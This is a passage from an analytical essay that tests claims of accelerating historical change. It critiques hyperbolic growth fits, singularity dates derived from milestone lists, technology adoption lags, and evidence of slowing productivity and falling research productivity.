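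He plots one divided by the quantity. If output follows the hyperbola 1/(*a* − *kt*), its reciprocal is *a* − *kt*, which falls in a straight line. A take-off would make the line bend downwards. *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth* (2016) applies this method to the population of the former Soviet Union and finds a straight line from AD 1 to 1920, with no bend during the Industrial Revolution.

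Nielsen is right that a hyperbola on an ordinary graph can mislead the viewer, just as an exponential can. His plot of reciprocals has the opposite fault, because it squeezes large values together near zero. If world output in 1820 is at a height of 100 on such a graph, output in 2019 is at about 1. The hundredfold growth of the industrial era appears in the lower part of the graph, where even a big change in the growth rate is hard to see, and the fit depends mostly on the early figures, which are the least reliable.

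There are also very few figures to fit. Maddison estimated world output for AD 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, but for no years in between. Roodman built his own series mainly on Maddison's estimates, compared each figure with those before it on a percentage scale, and did find a break in the nineteenth century. This test is more sensitive than judging whether a line of reciprocals looks straight. Nielsen does not rule out breaks entirely, since *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) allows one major transition in the last 12,000 years, from one hyperbola to another.

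### Garfinkel's objections

In his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel rejects the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century. He argues that the data are too poor to show whether growth sped up much between early farming and the run-up to industrialisation. He also argues that a low growth rate before 1800 and a high one afterwards do not establish a law connecting growth with size. Two periods of constant growth rates separated by a single jump would also produce a strong correlation between growth rate and output.

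Rough arithmetic supports his doubt about the farming era. The population grew from four million in 10,000 BC to about 300 million around AD 1, which is a little over six doublings, or one every 1,600 years. The next doubling, to 600 million, also took more than 1,600 years. By these estimates, population growth did not speed up between the first farmers and the seventeenth century. The estimates are shaky and come from different authors, so they cannot prove that growth was constant, but they make it hard to treat steady acceleration over that period as established.

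In the comments below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested only whether *B* equals 1, although growth accelerates towards a singularity for any *B* above zero. This is correct, and it limits what Garfinkel's rejection of that value shows. Roodman also complained that almost nobody in the debate, including Hanson and Garfinkel, specifies how far the data may stray from a model before the model counts as refuted. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

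Garfinkel does not think the alternative to a hyperbola has to be three neat exponentials. Growth may instead have surged after each breakthrough and then slowed, or it may have been irregular within each era and stayed below a rough ceiling. He finds the irregular pattern the most likely of these alternatives. It would fit the pre-farming period especially well, since evolution and climate probably affected population more than invention did then.

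The essay also gathers radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions, which complicates the choice between one curve and separate jumps. Suppose the number of hunters stays at four million, while 40,000 farmers double every 900 years. At first the farmers make up 1% of the total population, which grows by less than 0.001% a year. After about 6,000 years they make up half of it, and it grows by almost 0.04% a year. The total's growth rate has risen smoothly about fiftyfold, though neither group's own growth rate changed. Local jumps can therefore add up to a smooth world curve, and global totals alone may not be enough to distinguish local jumps from a single worldwide acceleration.

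### Guesses and interpolation

Most of these analyses depend on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 book, the *Atlas of World Population History*. De Long used its figures back to 10,000 BC, and Hanson took them from De Long. Roodman took them directly from the book, and Maddison generally preferred them. McEvedy and Jones were frank about their methods, writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

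Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, thinks it happened too often for the figures to support statistical work. His paper *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2023) criticises economists who have used such estimates for every country over two thousand years. He says most country figures before 1500, and many later ones, are little more than guesses. He also objects that McEvedy and Jones often worked out a population from their opinion of how the local economy was doing. An economist who then uses population to measure economic growth is partly measuring that opinion.

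Other historical estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades, so this agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. A database for climate research gives error margins of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. When a model misses such figures by less than 2% on average, its error is much smaller than the error in the figures themselves.

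Filling in missing years can by itself create a pattern. Suppose historians know a population at only two dates, 100 in year 0 and 400 in year 1000, and want to estimate it for year 500.

| Rule for filling the gap | Year 500 | Growth in first half | Growth in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 250 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Exponential | 200 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Hyperbolic | 160 | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |

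Every row has the same two real observations, so whether growth slows, stays constant or accelerates depends only on the rule used to invent the other points. An analyst who saw only the finished series could easily mistake the resulting pattern for a finding. Inventing more points would make the pattern look better established without adding any information.

The series that both sides use contain many steps of this kind. De Long had no income data for the distant past, so he took the relation between population growth and income from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War and applied it back to one million BC. He also added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better goods. The same adjustment to Roodman's series would cut the average doubling time since 1820 from 30 years to about 23, and this assumption alone would make the industrial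 jump look larger. Roodman instead set income at $400 a person in 10,000 BC and let it rise in proportion to population between Maddison's dates. His series therefore has income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, though historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

Such choices can reverse the answer to Garfinkel's question. In Maddison's estimates, income growth speeds up after 1000, with world income per person falling from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000 and then climbing to $566 by 1500. With De Long's method, growth slows down after 1000, with income rising from $404 to $494 in the first thousand years and only to $512 in the next five hundred.

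Roodman tested whether errors in old figures affected his forecast. In one test he cut the earliest figures to about a third, and in another he nearly tripled them, with smaller changes to later ones. His forecast date for infinity moved only to 2050 or 2043. This is reassuring about the date but not about the shape of the curve before 1500, because he moved all the figures in the same direction each time, whereas interpolation distorts the pattern between them.

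### What could tell the two readings apart

The most useful evidence would be growth rates within the farming era, estimated without relying on any theory of the economy. Radiocarbon dates might supply them, since the number of dated remains from each century roughly indicates a region's population. A growth rate that jumped when farming arrived and then stayed level for thousands of years would favour separate modes, while one that kept rising as populations grew would favour a single accelerating curve.

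Another test would be to compare continents that had no contact with one another. If growth depends on how many people can share ideas, as the single curve assumes, the Americas should have accelerated later than Eurasia because their population was smaller. Roodman considered this test but gave it up because McEvedy and Jones give figures for only seven dates in the Americas before Europeans arrived. For industrialisation, wage and price records could help, and those for France are good from 1280. A gradual rise in growth rates before 1700 would suggest that the Industrial Revolution was part of a longer process, while centuries of ups and downs without a trend would suggest that it was a separate event.

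If the world economy is still growing by about 3% a year in the late 2030s, Roodman's curve will have failed as clearly as the population forecast did. That would not rule out Hanson's modes, because a jump can follow any length of steady growth. If growth does speed up, a rate that kept climbing as the economy got larger would support the curve, while a quick change to a new constant rate would support the jumps.

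## Milestones, adoption times and the pace of social change

Population and output measure change only indirectly. The invention of writing was surely a large change, but it appears in these series only through its later effects on population and income. Some writers have therefore tried to measure the pace of change directly, usually by listing the major events of history and measuring the gaps between them. They argue that if the gaps keep shrinking, premise 1 is true of change in general.

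### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known claim of this kind is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and a 2001 essay. It holds that evolution, first of living things and then of technology, speeds up because each advance provides better ways to make the next. In his model of computing, computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that power. Together, these assumptions produce exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise.

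He applies the same idea to technology as a whole. He claims that the rate at which fundamentally new methods appear doubles about every decade, so the twentieth century brought only 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will bring 20,000. Both figures apply the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, they fall to about 14 and 14,800. His date for the singularity, 2045, depends on when he expects machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence, not on a formula that reaches infinity.

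The doubling every decade is the part that needs evidence, and Kurzweil's evidence includes charts of milestones.

### From a list of events to a date

One of those charts uses the milestones of Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a chronology from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and a list of his own. He sorted the dates into time bins that widen logarithmically into the past, and turned each cluster into one of 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

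To turn the dates into a measure of change, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the time until the next. The resulting graph therefore contains no information except the dates.

Kurzweil plotted the gap after each event against the time before the present, with logarithmic scales. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who made his own list of 20 turning points from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc, plotted one divided by the gap, which gives the number of events per year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied Panov's method to both lists. With *t* as the calendar year, the best fits were

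events per year = 2.054/(2029 − *t*) for Modis's list

events per year = 1.886/(2027 − *t*) for Panov's list

These are hyperbolas, and Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential, but the two descriptions are compatible. In the exponential version of Modis's forecast, each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before: 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. The gaps shrink exponentially from one milestone to the next, but they add up to only about 25 years. Plotted against calendar time, the pattern is therefore hyperbolic, and infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2020, 25 years after the last one in 1995.

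Twenty years later, in an update under the same title, Modis wrote that this trend had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. He takes this as support for his preferred forecast, a logistic curve on which change slows. But someone who believed in the exponential trend could nominate the iPhone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots (2017), and the method provides no way to determine who is right.

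### How far the dates move

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) refitted the same two lists in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* and got different dates. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| List | Fitted by | Date of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis, exponential version | about 2020 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |
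| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |

The date of 2058 seems to be about 20 years too late. Modis counted his years back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the arrival of the Internet in 2015. Correcting this moves the date to about 2038, with a margin of error that includes 2029. The dates fitted to Panov's list still differ by 23 years depending on the technique, even though the events are the same.

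Bellina and colleagues think it is almost impossible to estimate such a date reliably, because the estimate depends so heavily on where the data end. To explain the curve, they propose that new things come from combining existing ones, and that the number of possible combinations grows very fast. If a combination of *i* elements succeeds with probability *α*^*i*, then a world with *M* elements produces new ones at a rate proportional to (1 + *α*)^*M*. Each new element therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + *α*, or about 1.67 on their fit to Modis's list, which makes the rate follow a hyperbola in calendar time.

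This account of invention is attractive but odd for these lists, since it treats the origin of the Milky Way and the discovery of agriculture as parts that someone could combine. The model also includes nothing that could limit growth. The authors conclude that its singularity can't be used to predict when a slowdown will come, which counts against reading the date as a warning.

They also caution that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous, and that a model with separate steps has no singularity. That is correct if the steps have a fixed length, such as a year. But their own forecast steps from milestone to milestone, at gaps of 45, 30 and 20 years, each about two-thirds of the last. Gaps that shrink this way add up to a finite total, so their dates still lead to a singularity, though a later one, with infinitely many milestones by about 2103.

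Korotayev doesn't expect infinite change either, and reads the singularity as a sign that acceleration will soon give way to deceleration, as happened with population growth. In the HSE University interview *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, he dates one singularity to 2018 and the next to 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. It is hard to see what observation would count against this claim, since the margin is so wide and the event need not be visible when it happens.

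### The chronicler who remembers recent events best

A more basic problem with the lists is that uneven memory of the past could produce the same pattern. A chronicler who remembers the recent past in detail and the distant past only in outline might name one great event from 25 years ago, one from 50 years ago, one from 100, and so on, doubling the distance each time. If he writes in 1600, his events fall in 800, 1200, 1400, 1500, 1550 and 1575. The gaps between them are 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years, and if they go on halving, history reaches its singularity in 1600. A chronicler with the same habits in 2000 names events from 1200, 1600, 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1975, finds the same gaps, and predicts a singularity in 2000.

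The mathematics is simple. An event *x* years before the chronicler's time is followed by another *x*/2 years before it, so the gap is *x*/2 and the rate is 2/*x*. If he writes in year *T*, his graph shows

events per year = 2/(*T* − *t*)

This is the formula Korotayev found, with almost the same numerator. It holds even if important events occurred at a constant rate throughout history, because it describes only which events the chronicler picked.

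The fitted dates of 2027 and 2029 fall about 25 years after Modis and Panov made their lists, whereas the thought experiment puts the singularity in the year of writing. This is probably because writers hesitate to call anything very recent a milestone. With strict halving, a milestone in 1950 would be followed by others in about 1975 and 1988. But the next milestone after 1950 is in 1995 on Modis's list and 1991 on Panov's, and these long last gaps push the fitted date into the future.

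In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raises this objection to his own list. He shows that the main chapters of history since modern humans left Africa fit intervals that halve each time and converge on about 2040. He then warns that he may have picked events to suit, because he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence. He suggests that a historian in 1525 could have noted Western printing in about 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted a convergence around 1540. Perhaps people and their history books give equal space to longer stretches of time the further back they look. In that case, prophets in every century would find that events were speeding up towards their own time.

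Modis's method may add to the effect. He chose his widening bins so that each would receive one cluster of dates, and such bins tend to produce milestones evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. He says he saw the clusters on ordinary graphs before choosing the bins. The most recent part of the curve also rests on only two lists, Sagan's and Modis's own, because no others covered the twentieth century, and the calendar format distorted Sagan's dates.

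### Whether independent lists answer the objection

The usual reply is that people working separately have found the same curve. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, writes that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently arrived at a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that this overstates the agreement, since the Australian, Graeme Snooks, did not calculate a singularity and Panov's date was 2004.

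Korotayev replies more carefully. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and shared no sources. Modis used Western works in English, while most of Panov's sources were Russian. Their lists differ greatly, especially for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet each list fits a hyperbola that explains 99.9% of the variation, and the two curves give singularity dates only two years apart. Korotayev had doubted such lists until he saw this result, and he republished the analysis in 2025.

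The reply rules out copying and makes it unlikely that one man's taste produced the curve. It doesn't answer the chronicler objection, because both men wrote within a few years of 2000. If people generally remember the past in less detail the further back it lies, two writers of the same period will produce the same curve from different sources. The differences between the lists fit this objection rather well, since the lists still share the spacing of events, which is what memory would determine. A list from 1600 or 1800 that pointed to the twenty-first century would be much better evidence.

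The near-perfect fit is also less impressive than it sounds. The events span billions of years, and the gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the present. On a logarithmic scale this long, points can miss the line by a factor of two and the fit will still explain nearly all the variation.

Korotayev also notes that the 1960 population formula gives almost the same date, and that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between successive turning points while the gaps between them shrank by a factor of about 2.7. But the two factors have to be similar if population follows a hyperbola towards 2027 and the turning points crowd towards the same year, because population and the frequency of turning points then both grow in inverse proportion to the time left. The match therefore adds nothing to the fact that both curves point to roughly the same date.

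Modis has conceded more than most defenders. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) repeats a passage from 2012 admitting that forgetting alone would be enough to explain the crowding of milestones. Somebody had told him to include Facebook, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what it was. He now replies that a handful of the most important events should still be remembered. His forecasts also depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which is too recent for people to have forgotten events of that importance.

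That is a fair point about the loss of old events, but the objection is also about the promotion of new ones. The latest milestone in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", so the list now includes products like Facebook. Older entries have also moved. In the version Kurzweil used, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and fire 325,000 years ago. In the new list, fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* follows 300,000 years ago. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 dates for the 2025 paper, which Modis checked and edited. A program trained mostly on recent writing is likely to reflect the outlook of recent writers.

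Figures for population and output, which don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, show that history did accelerate over the last few centuries. But the lists of milestones would look much the same with or without acceleration, so they give premise 1 almost no additional support. Records made at the time are safer evidence because they don't depend on what people later remember. Bellina and colleagues also studied US patents, which clerks counted as they were issued, and found exponential growth since about 1900, with no singularity. Patent counts have their own faults, since they depend on the law and on what companies choose to protect.

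### Adoption lags

Another way to measure the pace of change without relying on memory is to ask how long inventions take to reach people. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Since records of first use are often missing, they inferred the lag from the shape of the later adoption curve, which is steep soon after a technology arrives and then flattens. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags than older ones.

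The cut-off date could explain part of such a trend. If the data end in 2003, a technology invented in 1983 can't show a lag of more than 20 years, because countries that still lack it have no lag to measure. But Comin and Hobijn found that lags had been shortening throughout the two centuries, and the cut-off matters little for railways or the telegraph. Their finding is much better evidence of acceleration than a list of milestones.

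A shorter adoption lag means that technologies spread faster, not that they are invented faster. If inventors produce one major technology a year and a country's adoption lag falls from 45 years to 5 over a century, the country receives 140 technologies in that century instead of 100, because it is catching up on old inventions while new ones keep coming. When the lag stops falling, the country goes back to receiving one a year. People who live through the catch-up period see faster change than their grandparents did, but the effect is temporary because the lag can't fall below zero.

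A technology can also arrive without many people using it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) separated when a technology arrives from how much it is eventually used. Two countries differ in lag if telephone use follows the same curve in both but starts 30 years later in one, and in depth if it levels off in one at a tenth of the other's level. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in lags but fell further behind in depth. According to their model, these two changes account for about 80% of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

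For premise 3, how widely a country uses a technology probably matters more than when the technology first arrives. A bookkeeper's training keeps its value as long as most firms in the country keep paper ledgers, even if one bank in the capital bought a computer decades ago.

Generative AI shows the same contrast within a rich country. By the usual definition, ChatGPT's adoption lag was close to zero, because people in much of the world could use it within months of its release in November 2022. Its weekly users grew eightfold, from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population, according to OpenAI. Use by American firms grew more slowly over roughly the same period. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose by a factor of 2.6, from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9.7% in August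 2025.

The two figures measure different things. Someone who asks one question a week counts as a user, while a firm whose employees use chatbots without telling anyone may answer no. The bureau has since widened its question to cover any business function, so later figures are not directly comparable. Still, the difference is in the direction Comin and Mestieri's work would suggest, because a firm takes years to reorganise its work around a new tool that a person can sign up for in a minute.

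The near-zero lag also depends on what counts as the invention. The lag for the same product is more than 60 years if it is measured from the first artificial neural networks of the 1950s.

### Evidence for Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

Adoption data measure how fast tools spread, but not how much they change people's lives. Rosa's distinction between technical acceleration, social change and the pace of life is useful because the evidence for the three is uneven.

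Technical acceleration has the most support. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* compares times for a journey around the world. Magellan's ships took more than two years in the sixteenth century, Jules Verne's travellers 80 days in the nineteenth, and a plane two weeks in 1945. The time therefore halved about once a century at first and then about once every 30 years. Supersonic airliners were faster still, but airlines stopped flying them in 2003.

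Heylighen also calculates that information travels about 100 billion times faster than it did 200 years ago. A letter of 10,000 bytes that spends a month on horseback moves at 0.03 bits a second, a telegraph operator sends 3, and the best optical fibres carry billions. The comparison exaggerates the increase, since it sets one letter against a cable that thousands of people share. A courier with a thousand letters in his bag carried 30 bits a second, ten times as much as the telegraph. The telegraph's advantage was that it cut the delay from weeks to minutes. Even with a generous correction for shared use, the increase is enormous.

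The American sociologist Hornell Hart had made similar measurements between the 1930s and the 1950s, using series such as speed records and the range of weapons. He found that a single technique tends to follow an S-shaped curve like the logistic. The record as a whole can still accelerate, because a new technique with a higher limit takes over, as jets did from propellers. Hart's approach improves on milestone lists because anyone can check a speed record. But he still had to choose the series, and speed and weapon range were bound to show spectacular growth. Records also describe the best machine in existence, which may affect very few people.

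The evidence for faster social change is thinner. Rosa argues that jobs and families used to outlast generations, then changed about once a generation, and now change within a single life. Sons once inherited their fathers' trades, later generations chose their own, and people now expect several jobs and perhaps more than one marriage. This is plausible as a description of the last four centuries in Europe, but doubtful for recent decades. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American employee had been with the same employer for 3.5 years in January 1983 and 3.9 years in January 2024. If working lives had become steadily less stable, that figure should have fallen. Job tenure is an imperfect measure, because the work can change completely while the employer stays the same. A closer test would be occupational churn, which is how much the shares of workers in different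 occupations change.

Researchers can study the pace of life using diaries in which people record how they spend each day. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that between 1965 and 2003 American men gained roughly six to nine hours of leisure a week and women four to eight. The feeling of being rushed is therefore not simply a result of having less free time. This doesn't refute Rosa, who is interested in how much people try to fit into their time, because an extra hour can feel short if there are more ways to spend it. Feeling rushed is also a poor guide to whether training lasts, since people can be busier every year while doing work they learned decades ago.

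## Evidence that the pace levelled off in the twentieth century

Premise 2 is that the speed-up continues. The richest countries are the best place to test this, because they already use the most advanced methods and can't grow faster by copying others. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon (2014) puts the average growth of American output per person at 2.0% a year between 1891 and 2007. At that rate, output per person rises about tenfold over the period, which transformed American life, but steady growth of 2% is not acceleration.

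An average over 116 years can hide a rising trend, so the growth rates within the period matter more. They rose in the early twentieth century, stayed high for about fifty years, and then fell.

### Gordon's two-step slowdown

In *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, Gordon (2018) measures growth in output per hour of work between years with similar unemployment, so that booms and recessions don't distort the result. Output per hour grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75% from 1970 to 2006 and 0.97% from 2006 to 2016. The doubling time therefore lengthened from about 25 years to 40 and then to more than 70. Growth in 1920–1970 was more than a percentage point faster than in 1890–1920, according to an article by Gordon published by the IMF (2016).

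Output per hour can rise because workers have better methods or because they have more machines. To isolate the effect of better methods, economists calculate growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth that increases in labour and capital do not account for. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours of work by 1% and capital by 3%, and that labour earns 70% of income and capital 30%. The extra inputs account for 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 percentage points of growth, and the remaining 1.4 points are growth in total factor productivity. Because it is a remainder, it also includes any errors in the other figures. The table gives Gordon's estimates for the United States, as reported by Daily Quiddity (2016), and the doubling times they imply.

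| Period | Growth of total factor productivity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% a year | 37 years |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% a year | 122 years |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% a year | 68 years |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% a year | 174 years |

The figures from Daily Quiddity, which is only a blog, average 0.64% a year after 1970, about a third of the earlier rate. That agrees with Gordon's own summary in his Prospect essay, *The end of economic growth*, which gives "barely a third".

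Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that the inventions of the late nineteenth century changed more of life than computers have. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine affected every home and industry, and many of the changes, such as the move from farms to cities or from outdoor toilets to indoor plumbing, could happen only once. Computers transformed office work and raised American productivity growth from 1996 to 2006, but they did much less for building, transport, health care or teaching. Years of schooling also increased more slowly after 1980, though Gordon calculates that this explains only a small part of the slowdown.

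He also calculates how fast output per hour would have to grow for the next 50 years to bring as much change as the previous 150. It has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1865, so it would have to grow by 6% a year, more than twice as fast as in the best half-century on record. The modern economy is therefore far from the acceleration that premise 2 describes, though the calculation does not show that such growth is impossible.

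American productivity growth has recovered somewhat since Gordon wrote. Output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Quarterly figures are less informative because they fluctuate and are revised. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) gave an annual rate of 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025. For the second quarter of 2026, it first published 1.4%, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), then revised it to 2.1%.

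Growth of 2.2% a year is a real improvement, and it is faster than the 1.3% that Gordon forecast in 2014 for the following decades. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because he measures the whole economy, where productivity usually grows more slowly than in business alone. But that difference doesn't seem large enough to explain the whole gap, so his forecast may well prove too pessimistic. Even so, 2.2% is below the 2.82% of 1920–1970, so growth has only partly returned to its earlier rate.

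### Quality, delays and catching up

Official figures surely miss some improvements in quality, and Gordon lists mismeasurement among the possible causes of the slowdown. A smartphone replaces a camera, a map and a music player, and many of the services on it are free, so they add little to measured output. But mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the missing part has grown. If productivity had kept growing at 2.82% a year after 2006, the statistics would have missed about 1.85 points of growth every year, or a fifth of output after ten years. Earlier statistics also missed a great deal, such as the value of antibiotics and of children who survived. De Long's allowance for better goods, an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000, adds only about 0.7 points a year if spread evenly, which makes growth faster in every period but doesn't make it accelerate.

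A better reply is that major technologies take decades to raise productivity. Most of the inventions behind the boom of 1920–1970 date from before 1900, and firms had mainframe computers in the 1960s, thirty years before the productivity gains of the late 1990s. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) find that past disruptions often involved gradual adoption. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence against a boom in the 2030s. But these delays produce waves, in which growth rises as a technology spreads and falls once most firms have it. Acceleration would require each wave to be faster than the last, and so far the computer wave has been slower and shorter than the one before it.

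Another possibility is that the speed-up moved to other countries. Gordon's figures for annual percentage growth in output per hour allow a partial check.

| Period | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 6.71 | 4.76 | 2.61 |
| 1970–1996 | 3.47 | 2.73 | 1.50 |
| 1996–2006 | 2.47 | 1.50 | 2.38 |
| 2006–2016 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

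For a worker in these parts of East Asia, the postwar decades were far more disruptive than anything Americans experienced. Output per hour rose about 3.7-fold between 1950 and 1970, compared with 1.7-fold in the United States. Gordon attributes the fast growth in East Asia and Europe to rebuilding after the war and to the late adoption of inventions that Americans already had. Both sources of growth ran out, and by 2006–2016 all three regions were growing slowly. China, India and other countries have since been catching up in much the same way, which helps explain why world output has grown faster than American output. This kind of growth can't accelerate indefinitely, because countries catching up eventually run out of existing methods to adopt.

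### Research that buys less growth

Rich countries might also have stopped accelerating because they lost interest in research. The evidence points the other way. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compare growth with the effort that went into producing it:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

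The growth rate measures how fast the target of the research, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, is growing. The effective number of researchers is spending on research divided by the pay of a highly educated worker. If a firm spends $100 million on research when such workers earn $100,000, it has 1,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money goes on equipment. If growth of 2% a year took 1,000 researchers a generation ago and takes 2,000 now, research productivity has halved.

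The table gives some of their results. The crop figures include research on pests and weeds as well as on seeds, and the medical figures measure effort by the number of published clinical trials.

| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
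| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | 0.6 (a rise) |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23 | 41 |

Computer chips, the most famous example of rapid progress, are also the clearest case of a steady pace. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, which is growth of 35% a year. The doubling time didn't shrink, although keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. That factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on which research is counted, and the published version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) keeps the figure of 18.

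The medical results are less convincing. Researchers can publish more trials without doing more research, for instance by running several small trials instead of a large one. When Bloom and colleagues count all publications on cancer instead of trials alone, research productivity falls by a factor of only 1.2. It also rose until the mid-1980s before falling. For new drugs, it fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, but by 2014 it had recovered enough to be down by a factor of only 5. In a sample of American companies, research productivity fell by an average of about 9% a year, though it rose in a minority of them.

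The 41-fold fall for the whole economy is less alarming than it looks, because a factor of 23 comes from the rise in research effort and only the remaining factor of about 1.8 from slower growth. The fall is measured against the assumption that 23 times as much research should have produced 23 times as much growth. If total factor productivity grew by 1.5% a year at the start, it should have been growing by about 35% a year at the end. Many standard growth models imply this seemingly absurd expectation, as does the simplest form of Kremer's model, in which technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Whatever the merits of that rule for the farming era, it fails badly for the period since the 1930s.

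Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects to using constant percentage growth as the benchmark. If every good idea added the same fixed amount to output, a constant number of researchers would produce a falling growth rate even though ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues largely accept this, and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection weakens the claim that ideas are running out, but it doesn't support premise 2, which requires the growth rate to rise.

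Large firms may be spending more on research that only protects their market position, so some of the measured research effort may not be a search for new ideas. In that case, the decline in research productivity would not mean that ideas are inherently harder to find, and better incentives could improve it.

### Why more researchers don't make growth accelerate

Bloom and colleagues summarise their findings with a simple equation. If *A* is the level of technology and *S* the effective number of researchers, then

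growth rate of *A* = *αS*/*A*^*β*

where *α* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly progress gets harder. They estimate that *β* is about 0.2 for computer chips and more than 3 for the whole economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chips improved so much, not because each improvement made the next one especially difficult.

Suppose that *β* is 3.4, which is Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy, and that technology is growing by 1.5% a year. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves in about 20 years. To keep it at 1.5%, the number of researchers has to grow by 3.4 × 1.5% = 5.1% a year, doubling about every 14 years. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. To make growth accelerate, research effort would have to grow even faster.

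Growing richer doesn't by itself let a country hire those researchers, because their pay rises along with everyone else's. If output and wages both double and the country spends the same share of its output on research, it can afford exactly as many researchers as before. The number grows only if the population grows or research takes a larger share of output. That share can't grow forever, and population growth is slowing.

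In Kremer's model of a farming economy, better technology supported a larger population, which in turn produced more inventors. The demographic transition ended this cycle. Growth in the last century depended on drawing more and more people into research, and nothing in that process guarantees that the supply of new researchers will continue.

### Counts of inventions and disruptive papers

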